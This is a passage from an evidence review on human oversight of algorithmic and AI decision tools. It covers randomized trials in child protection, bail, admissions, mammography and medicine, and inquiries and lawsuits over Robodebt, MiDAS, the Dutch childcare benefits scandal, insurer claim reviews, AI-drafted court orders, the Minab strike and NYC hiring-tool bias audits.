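Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that child protection workers can improve on a score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of Allegheny County, whose staff Green treated as an exception to the usual failures of oversight. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues found that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 9% when workers used the algorithm, compared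 with 20% for the algorithm alone. According to Grimon and Mills, a trial of a similar tool in another agency by Fitzpatrick and colleagues was too small to measure effects on children's health.

### College admissions with two equally good models

Two equally accurate models can give the same applicant different scores. If decision-makers follow whichever score they see, the decision may depend on which model the institution happened to choose.

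Lee and colleagues ran a randomized trial at a selective US university during its 2022 admissions round. They trained two models on slightly different sets of past applications to predict who would be admitted. Each model scored every applicant from 1 to 10, and admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. The models gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants.

For these applicants, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The effect did not grow consistently with the gap between the scores. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions hardly depended on which score they saw, and that the data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so an effect of one percentage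 point would increase an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter.

The trial can't establish whether the officers ignored the scores or used them but discounted small differences. Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, but this would happen even if nobody looked at the scores, because the models were predicting the officers' decisions. The trial also had no group without scores, so it can't show whether the scores improved admissions.

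The result differs sharply from that of the laboratory experiment in which people's hiring choices closely matched biased recommendations. Unlike those participants, the admissions officers were all experienced, had essays and reference letters to read, and understood the score to be a rough guide to where to focus rather than a recommendation. Any of these differences could explain the different results.

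### Bail decisions in Wisconsin

Courts in more than 40 US jurisdictions have used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which predicts whether an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. It uses the person's age and about eight facts about charges and criminal history. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a formula turned the scores into a recommendation either to release the person on a signature or to require cash bail. A randomised trial made this recommendation available in half of the hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

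*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), the first analysis of early data, found little overall effect on decisions, but signs that the tool made them more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), found modest shifts towards the recommendations. For example, among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% were released on a signature when the tool was available and 58% when it was not.

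These shifts did not change what happened afterwards. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the tool and 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness also did not differ significantly.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that the bail decision would change the behavior of only about 5% of arrested people. If so, even perfect recommendations could have prevented misconduct by at most that share.

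The trial had no group in which the PSA alone determined bail, but Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data from 1,891 cases to calculate the range of results such a group could have produced. Across that whole range, following the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did. The judge clearly did better if an unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data do not show whether the judge or the PSA did better. Grimon and Mills point out that this analysis evaluates only one judge.

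Studies without randomisation have found more favourable results. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants without an increase in missed court appointments or new charges. But the county also changed other policies, so the assessment may not explain the result. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judges' decisions, describes a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

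### When judges override

Judges often depart from risk tools' recommendations. In Dane County, the judge went against the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where she could see it. Her decisions matched it in the rest, but she may not have been following it, because she also often agreed with recommendations she had never seen. A 2024 version of Ben-Michael and colleagues' paper gives the counts.

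| Decision against the recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended bail, judge released on a signature | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Tool recommended release on a signature, judge demanded bail | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Total | 284 of 943 (30%) | 232 of 948 (24%) |

Seeing the tool's recommendation changed the judge's rate of disagreement with it by less than 6 percentage points. A regulator who looked only at the 76% agreement rate might conclude that the judge relied heavily on the tool. To tell whether the tool influenced the judge or the two simply agreed, the regulator also needs a group of cases that the judge decides without the recommendation.

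Whether overrides improve decisions depends on the judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges in a court that assigns cases at random, which allowed a fair comparison between judges. About 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the two groups seemed to respond to different information. The more successful judges were less likely to release defendants who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. These patterns are uncertain because the study covered only 62 judges, but they suggest that extra information helps only if the reviewer knows which parts of it matter.

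Overrides can also add disparity. Kentucky set a default bail decision based on risk scores and let judges depart from it. Lee and colleagues cite Albright's finding that judges overrode the default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which widened the racial gap in detention. An audit of the scores alone would have missed this effect.

Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia's introduction of risk scores for sentencing as a natural experiment. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but the hoped-for gains in public safety did not appear. Judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. They also departed from the scores in ways that gave Black defendants longer sentences.

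Not all of these departures are prediction errors. Youth raises the risk of reoffending, but a judge may reasonably think it also reduces blame. A study that counts only reoffending will classify leniency toward young defendants as a mistake, although sentencing has other purposes. This explanation does not justify the longer sentences for Black defendants.

The Virginia judges used the scores less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this as reassurance about automation bias, since the judges did not become more dependent on the tool. But the evidence comes mostly from simple scores in a few American courts, and it may not apply to a language model that drafts a whole decision, which a busy judge could sign without forming her own view.

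The small effects in these courts also show that simulations can be misleading. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that following a machine-learning model's bail recommendations could reduce crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The estimate assumes that the recommendations replace the judges' decisions. If judges still make the decisions, the only changes are those they accept, including any they should have rejected.

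### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is the usual practice. In the other, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk. The radiologists could also see areas the system had marked as suspicious.

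Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers, with 44% fewer readings by radiologists and almost the same rate of false alarms. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of *interval cancers*, those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next appointment, because finding only harmless extra cancers would not reduce it.

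In the final results, published by Gommers and colleagues in *The Lancet* in 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. This 12% reduction could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had set out to show that screening with AI was no more than 20% worse, and they did. Screening with AI also detected a larger share of all cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8% without it.

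MASAI shows that radiologists could do much less reading without missing noticeably more cancers, and they probably missed fewer. It does not show that fewer women die. The trial used one AI product in one country, and most of the radiologists were experienced. Their AI system was also rarely wrong, whereas the radiologists in the laboratory experiment followed frequent false suggestions.

### AI stethoscopes that doctors stopped using

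In Britain, the TRICORDER trial gave AI stethoscopes to 96 general practices and compared them with 109 practices that had none. The device checks the heart's sounds and electrical activity for signs of heart failure, an irregular heartbeat and valve disease. Doctors decided when to use it.

The practices with the device did not diagnose more heart failure overall. But among patients whom doctors examined with it, heart failure diagnoses were about 2.3 times as common as among similar patients in the other practices. After a year, about 70% of the practices with the device had stopped using it or rarely used it.

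Low use plausibly explains the overall result. If a device doubles detection but doctors use it on only one in fifty of the patients who might benefit, detection across the whole practice rises by only 2%. But the more favourable comparison is less reliable, because the trial randomised practices and doctors then chose which patients to examine. They probably chose those they already suspected of having heart disease, and matching on medical records can't fully correct for that suspicion.

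### Measured skill loss in colonoscopy

Bainbridge argued that people who monitor an automated system lose the skills they need to take over from it. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues looked for such a loss among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible polyps during colonoscopies. The doctors still performed some colonoscopies without the system, so the researchers could compare their unaided work before and after its introduction.

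In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This is one of the few measurements of skill loss in real patients, but the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for those months. The centres also performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed, and the patients may have been different. In the examinations with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. Something else had probably changed too, unless the AI made the doctors worse while they were using it.

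Wang and Baiocchi's proposed trial design could rule out a general rise in workload as the cause, because such a rise would also affect the doctors who never had the AI.

### Conditions where people and AI did better together

The child protection and breast screening trials are the best evidence here that people can do better with AI than without it. Comparing them with the other studies suggests several conditions that may matter, although none of the trials varied them directly.

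In both trials, the tool provided useful information. Colorado children with higher scores later had more hospital visits linked to maltreatment, while in Dane County the scores only weakly distinguished reliable defendants from unreliable ones. The decision could also change the outcome, since an investigation can protect a child and an early diagnosis can help a patient. Bail, however, seems to have had little effect on how most defendants behaved.

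In Colorado and Sweden, the tool was part of the routine. Colorado teams checked for a score at a fixed point in their meeting, after someone had read out the new report, and the Swedish system scored every examination before a radiologist saw it. But British doctors had to remember the stethoscope and decide to use it during each short appointment.

People and AI also had different jobs. In Colorado the model summarised the past and the team judged the new allegation. Grimon and Mills think keeping the allegation out of the model may have helped, because the workers knew exactly what they had to add. In Sweden the AI directed the radiologists' effort towards the examinations most likely to show cancer. The judges had extra information too, but nobody had told them which parts the algorithm lacked or which parts predicted misconduct, and most of their overrides made decisions worse.

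Group discussion may have helped in Colorado as well, because one worker can question another's reading of a score. Larger teams reduced some disparities more than smaller teams did, but their effects on harm did not differ measurably, and the county had not assigned team sizes at random.

Neither trial directly shows that people and AI together did better than the AI would have done alone. In the Colorado trial, that conclusion depends on the modelled rule, and MASAI had no group in which the AI alone read the mammograms.

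## Inquiries and court cases: how wrong outputs became wrong decisions

A trial measures a tool's average effect in an institution that agreed to test it, while inquiries and lawsuits start from harm to particular people and look for the cause. Some investigators can force an organisation to hand over its records. The royal commission on Australia's Robodebt scheme received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

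Inquiries and court cases are good evidence of how an error got past every check. They can't show how common these failures are, because nobody holds an inquiry into a system that works or a mistake that a caseworker promptly corrected. For each wrong refusal that reached a court, reviewers may have caught ten others or none. The cases below also differ in how much has been proved.

| Case | What the system did | State of the evidence |
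|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Calculated benefit debts | Findings of a royal commission |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Accused benefit claimants of fraud | State audits and reviews, plus allegations in lawsuits |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Scored applications for risk | Findings of a regulator and a parliamentary inquiry |
| nH Predict, UnitedHealth | Predicted how long patients would need care | Allegations that the company denies |
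| PXDX, Cigna | Picked out insurance claims for refusal | Press reports and allegations that the company disputes |
| Two US federal court orders | Drafted legal text | The judges' own explanations |
| School strike, Minab | Combined intelligence and helped plan strikes | Press accounts of an unpublished inquiry |

### Robodebt: a year's income divided by 26

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services tried to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. A person's benefit for each fortnight depended on their income in that fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual figures. The department often estimated fortnightly income by *income averaging*, which divides a year's income equally among its 26 fortnights.

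Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the year's income over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each. The student appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, so the Robodebt system calculates a debt. An expert witness to the Robodebt Royal Commission, writing for Austaxpolicy, explains that the method assumed steady earnings all year. This was especially unlikely for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* found that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

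Before Robodebt, staff treated a mismatch between tax and benefit records as a reason to investigate, and could ask the employer for payslips. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. Under the scheme, the department sent up to 20,000 letters a week, and the main remaining check was that recipients could correct the figures online. If they did not, the department usually used averaged figures.

Other checks did find the error. Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled repeatedly that averaging alone could not prove a debt. But neither these rulings nor several inquiries by oversight agencies stopped the scheme, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The tribunal did not publish first-level rulings, and the department complied with each one without appealing, so no higher court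 considered the method. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reports that the commission also criticised the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner's office.

APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme was heavily criticised in public by the end of 2016 but continued for almost three more years. It ended in November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government repaid about A$750 million and paid A$112 million in a first settlement. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

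### MiDAS: fraud findings with no reviewer

Michigan's unemployment agency used a $47 million system, MiDAS, that a state report described as designed to operate without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). MiDAS approved and paid benefits, then later reversed its approvals and demanded the money back with penalties. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015.

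Michigan has not fully explained where the errors began. Government Technology describes a possible fault in moving data from a 30-year-old mainframe, which officials would neither confirm nor deny. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit, claimants alleged that MiDAS spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter. If the claimants are right, Michigan and Australia independently made nearly the same mistake.

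In principle, accused people could answer a questionnaire and then appeal. The claimants alleged that the questionnaires went to online accounts they no longer checked, and that MiDAS treated a failure to reply as fraud. These claims remain allegations, but the state auditor found that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014. As a result, people could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

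Local reporters, lawsuits and the auditor exposed the problem. The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, although Government Technology reports that officials should have known about the data problem more than a year earlier. The 93% error rate that made MiDAS notorious came from a first review of about 22,000 cases. The full review, completed in 2017, covered 40,195 fully automated findings and reversed 85% of them.

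Early in the review, only 13% of the reversed cases led to refunds, totaling $722,093, according to the State of Michigan (2017). In many of the others, the agency had not yet collected any of the penalty. By the end, the state was refunding more than $20.8 million, and in 2022 it settled a class action for another $20 million. Neither sum measures the harm of being falsely accused of fraud while looking for work.

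Staff must now review every accusation. But in Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021), a lawyer said that people still called every day with problems like the old ones. We can't tell from one lawyer's calls how common these problems are.

### Why these rule-based cases still matter

Robodebt and MiDAS produced debts and accusations largely by applying rules that people had written. Neither system resembled a language model that reads a claimant's file, so the two cases provide little evidence about which errors current AI systems make, or how often.

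These cases still show what happens after an error. The student's letter would look the same whether a formula or a neural network had calculated the debt, and she would have the same few weeks to find old payslips. Rule-based errors should be easier to stop. The flaw in averaging takes two sentences to explain, and the same input always produced the same mistake, yet Australia took more than four years to stop using it. An error in a learned model can be harder to describe and may affect only some combinations of facts, so a tribunal would have more trouble recognising it.

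### The Dutch risk model and the official who couldn't see the reason

The Dutch tax authority, which also paid childcare benefits, used a self-learning model to score benefit applications for the risk that they were incorrect. Officials manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) found that the model used nationality as a risk factor. According to Dutch News (2021), the model considered only whether applicants had Dutch citizenship, and it gave higher scores to those who did not.

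An official reviewed each selected application, which was meant to catch errors. But Amnesty International (2021) found that the official received no information about why the score was high. Without that information, the official couldn't judge whether the reason was, for example, a forged invoice or a Moroccan passport.

The model also learned from other suspicions. The tax authority kept a blacklist of possible fraudsters, with data on about a quarter of a million people. NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist* reports that an anonymous tip could be enough to put someone on the list, and that nobody could get off it. Being on the blacklist raised a family's risk score, according to a press account in the AI Incident Database. An anonymous tip could therefore raise a family's risk score years later.

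Much of the damage came from how officials and courts read the law, rather than from the model. A parent who could not document a small part of the childcare costs often had to repay the benefit for the entire year, and the country's highest administrative court upheld such decisions until 2019. A fairer model would have selected different families, but they would have gone through the same harsh process. Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that tens of thousands of parents wrongly faced accusations of fraud and demands for thousands of euros.

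The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 on the treatment of about 230 families who used one childcare agency. Journalists, a lawyer and two members of parliament then uncovered the wider pattern. In 2020 the data protection authority called the tax authority's use of second nationalities unlawful and discriminatory. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the tax authority still had 1.4 million people's dual nationality on file in 2018, four years after it should have deleted the data.

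The government resigned in January 2021 and offered affected parents at least €30,000 each. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million over the nationality data, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. It also fined the finance ministry €3.7 million over the blacklist, according to Dutch News (2022). Pinsent Masons reports that the tax authority removed nationality from the risk model in 2018 and finished deleting the data in 2020.

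The wider practice has been slower to change. In its annual report for 2023, the regulator said "very little has changed" in the government's use of algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). In May 2026, a state commission on discrimination recommended pausing data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until safeguards are in place, NL Times reported.

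### nH Predict: the dispute over who decided

In the two American insurance cases, the parties still dispute whether an algorithm made any of the decisions. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, runs Medicare Advantage plans, private plans within the public insurance programme for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. In a 2023 lawsuit, patients and their families allege that the company used these estimates to cut off coverage while patients still needed care.

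The company says the tool does not decide coverage. A spokesperson told Becker's (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*) that the tool is a guide for telling families and providers what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

A guide can still determine decisions if staff are worse off for departing from it. The news outlet STAT reported that managers set a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a single projected stay of 14 days, that would allow a difference of about three hours. If managers averaged the figure over many patients, individual stays could vary more, but an employee whose patients regularly needed longer would still miss the target. UnitedHealth disputes that it used the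 tool this way, and no court has ruled on the question.

The surviving claims concern a broken promise. The plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about:

- how nH Predict works, and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions
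- how the company assessed and paid the staff who recommended when care should end
- what its internal AI Review Board said about the tool.

The court did not require the company to produce the tool's source code, data or rules. The plaintiffs may therefore learn a lot about how staff used the predictions without being able to test whether the predictions were right.

The order also cites a US Senate report from October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is consistent with the allegations, but it doesn't prove that the tool caused the refusals or that they were wrong. The rate would also rise if an insurer stopped paying for unnecessary care.

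The case is still far from a verdict. In May 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) postponed the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of all affected members. By August the parties were arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a *filed-rate* defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). This defence can block claims that would have a court second-guess prices set through a regulator, and the plaintiffs want back part of what members paid for their plans.

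### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per refusal

At Cigna, another large insurer, doctors did sign the refusals. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that a system called PXDX checked whether the test or procedure on a claim was on the company's list of acceptable ones for the patient's diagnosis. The system sent claims that didn't match to company doctors, who could refuse them in batches without opening a patient's file. Over two months in 2022, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

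Cigna replied that PXDX is a simple sorting tool that does not use AI and that it speeds up payment for routine procedures. It also said that a refusal does not deny anyone care because the review comes after treatment. That is true, but the patient may still receive the bill.

Patients sued Cigna in California, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case continue. The plan documents said that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and the judge did not accept that an algorithm's match plus a signature clearly met this requirement. At that stage, the judge considered only whether the allegations, if true, would break the law, and made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did.

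### Current rules on AI in coverage review

Federal guidance from 2024 allows Medicare Advantage insurers to use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care. Insurers may not end coverage because of that prediction alone, and must consider the patient's own circumstances. A doctor or another suitable professional must review any refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

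Some states go further. Since January 2025, California has required that a licensed professional, not an AI system, decide whether care is medically necessary. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each refusal based on medical necessity individually and use independent judgement. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief by the US health policy organisation KFF, discusses both federal and state protections as Congress considers its own AI legislation.

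These rules specify who must make the decision. They would clearly forbid a system like MiDAS in health insurance. It is less clear how they would apply to a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim, because she is licensed and signs the decision herself. To enforce Arizona's requirement of independent judgement, a regulator would need logs of how doctors handled each claim.

### Two court orders that skipped the usual checks

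In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained serious errors. An opinion by Julien Neals, in New Jersey, in a shareholder lawsuit misquoted earlier rulings and misstated the outcomes of some of them. An order by Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, temporarily blocking a state law on diversity programmes named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law.

In letters that Senator Charles Grassley released in October 2025, both judges said that junior staff had used AI. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy. A law clerk in Wingate's chambers had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. These are the judges' own accounts, but because they admit a fault, they are more credible than a denial would be.

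Both chambers normally checked citations and drafts before publication, but in these cases each released a draft before doing so. Skipping a check is a different problem from automation bias and has a different remedy. A filing system that rejects any order without a record of the citation check would help more than training the clerk to be more sceptical.

The errors came to light because the party opposing each order had lawyers. Within days, Mississippi's attorneys asked Wingate to clarify his order. In the New Jersey case, a lawyer for the company wrote to Neals about three weeks after the opinion to point out the misquotations. Lawyers in another shareholder lawsuit had already cited Neals's opinion, so the error had begun to spread to other litigation. Neals has since put the ban on AI in writing. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review each draft, with printed copies of the cases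 it cites.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts differ, and Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT.

The Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike by 26 November 2026. Investigators submitted them in April to US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Members of Congress demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The administration had not directly accepted blame by then (Associated Press, 2026). Everything known about the cause therefore comes from journalists, their unnamed sources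 and public images.

These accounts agree that the error began with outdated US target records. The building had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the records still listed it as military. A visual investigation by The New York Times (2026) found that a fence had separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. The Decoder reports that an analyst had noted in 2019 that it was a school, but the note was in a tool not linked to the target database.

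Several checks existed on paper. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the usual procedure for targets chosen in advance:

1. Military lawyers examine the target list, and a known school comes off it.
2. In the last 24 to 48 hours, human reviewers look at each target again.
3. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images in detail.

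The third check depends on the second, because reviewers who saw only outdated information had little reason to ask for a comparison, much as Dana's caseworker had no reason to open the rheumatologist's letter. The targeting software also contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

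The role of AI is disputed. The military planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combined radar, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture and suggested which unit should strike a target and how (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target list over many years, and said that the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Six months later, Bloomberg reported on the unreleased review, citing officials involved in it. According to a summary in a partisan newsletter, Bloomberg's report listed overreliance on AI among the causes, alongside old intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software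 was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*).

Both accounts could be right. If a human record was wrong and Maven passed it on unchanged, the software worked as designed. But it also let the military hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Staff had reviewed many of these targets beforehand, but a faster process can still leave less time to question each one. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that unchallenged false assumptions often cause civilian deaths, and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies existing tasks.

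On the available evidence, the mistake at Minab probably did not begin in an AI output, so the case is a weak example of an inherited error in the strict sense. It is better evidence that an AI-enabled process can carry an old human error into a decision. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The duty to take those precautions applies whichever tool the military used.

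The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The new checks could help if they search outside the target database, because checks based on the same outdated records would repeat the error. Albergotti notes that an internet search would have found the school.

### How the checks came to depend on the person harmed

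In the benefit cases, the system's output took effect unless the affected person disproved it. Under Robodebt, the agency asked people for payslips that could be more than five years old, from employers that might have closed. Dutch parents had to account for a whole year of childcare costs. In Michigan, some people had to answer a fraud accusation without a proper explanation of it. An agency unsure of its own data can ask an employer or order an investigation. If it instead sends the claimant a deadline and she can't meet it, she may owe a debt that the agency never verified.

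A claimant may not answer a letter because they are guilty, have moved, are ill or can't understand it, but the agency records the same result in each case. The people least able to reply are therefore the most likely to be left with a wrong decision.

Staff in these organisations often lacked the means to correct wrong outputs. The Dutch officials could not see the reasons behind a score, and Cigna's doctors, if ProPublica's figures are right, had too little time. Staff can also lack authority. A caseworker who believed that income averaging was unlawful could perhaps correct one debt, but not the formula that would produce thousands more the next day. Blaming her for those debts would make her what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone held responsible for a failure she had little control over.

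Most organisations also handled complaints one at a time. Each tribunal member who rejected income averaging saw one claimant, one debt and one set of payslips, so a faulty scheme looked the same as an isolated mistake. The department saw all the rulings, but it could settle each case and keep using the formula, which was cheaper in the short run than admitting that every averaged debt was doubtful.

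Journalists, auditors and class actions put the cases side by side. The UnitedHealth lawsuit shows why such comparisons matter. The company wanted to begin with evidence about the named patients only, and the court refused. It also wanted to identify only the doctors who had reviewed those patients' claims, because thousands of current and former employees had taken part in such decisions. Evidence about a few patients could show whether a doctor read their files, but it would take evidence about thousands to show whether decisions generally followed the algorithm.

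### Why appeals don't reveal the error rate

An appeal can correct a decision only if the affected person suspects a mistake and has the strength to contest it. Patients in a nursing facility may also have to pay for their care during the appeal, without knowing whether they will be reimbursed. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs allege that about 0.2% of members appeal a refusal and that more than 90% of appeals succeed. If both figures are right, appeals correct about 18 of every 10,000 refusals.

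It is tempting to read the second figure as an error rate of 90%. But people who appeal differ from people who don't, and they are probably more likely to have a good case. Two invented agencies show how little the success rate reveals by itself:

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 500 | 5,000 |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 100 | 100 |
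| Rightly refused people who appeal | 25 | 25 |
| Appeals that succeed | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 400 | 4,900 |

Agencies A and B each receive 125 appeals and reverse 100 decisions, although B makes ten times as many mistakes. Their appeal figures match because 20% of wrongly refused people appeal at A, compared with 2% at B. Neither agency can see this rate.

A KFF analysis of Medicare Advantage found that insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. If every appeal was decided correctly, between 9.6% and 97.9% of all refusals were wrong. The range is this wide because nobody re-examined the refusals that weren't appealed. A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the insurer was careless, since the doctor may have sent in a document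 missing from the original request.

In Michigan, the state auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud accusations were upheld, and the later review of fully automated findings upheld 15%. These rates were close, so the appeals had roughly indicated how often the findings were wrong, but the agency could confirm this only by reopening the cases of people who had never appealed.

Appeals also reveal only errors that hurt the person who would appeal. A claimant who is overpaid has no reason to appeal, and neither does an applicant who got a job because a biased system ranked someone else too low. The rejected applicant may not know that a system was involved. Re-examining a random sample of all decisions, not only refusals, would reveal these errors and distinguish agency A from agency B.

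## Studies of audits as they are carried out

New York City was the first place to require employers to audit commercial hiring tools for bias. Researchers have studied the published audits, and state auditors have examined how the city enforces the law.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The duty to audit comes from New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began to enforce in July 2023. According to the DCWP's web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use a covered tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

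An independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. Dividing a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate gives its *impact ratio*. Here is an invented example:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 300 |
| Selected by the tool | 120 | 66 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 22% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.73 |

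US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*. The women's ratio, 0.73, is below that. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can comply by publishing the ratio and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply.

If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Employers often use a different cutoff. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the women's selection rate is a third of the men's, but the required audit would not show this.

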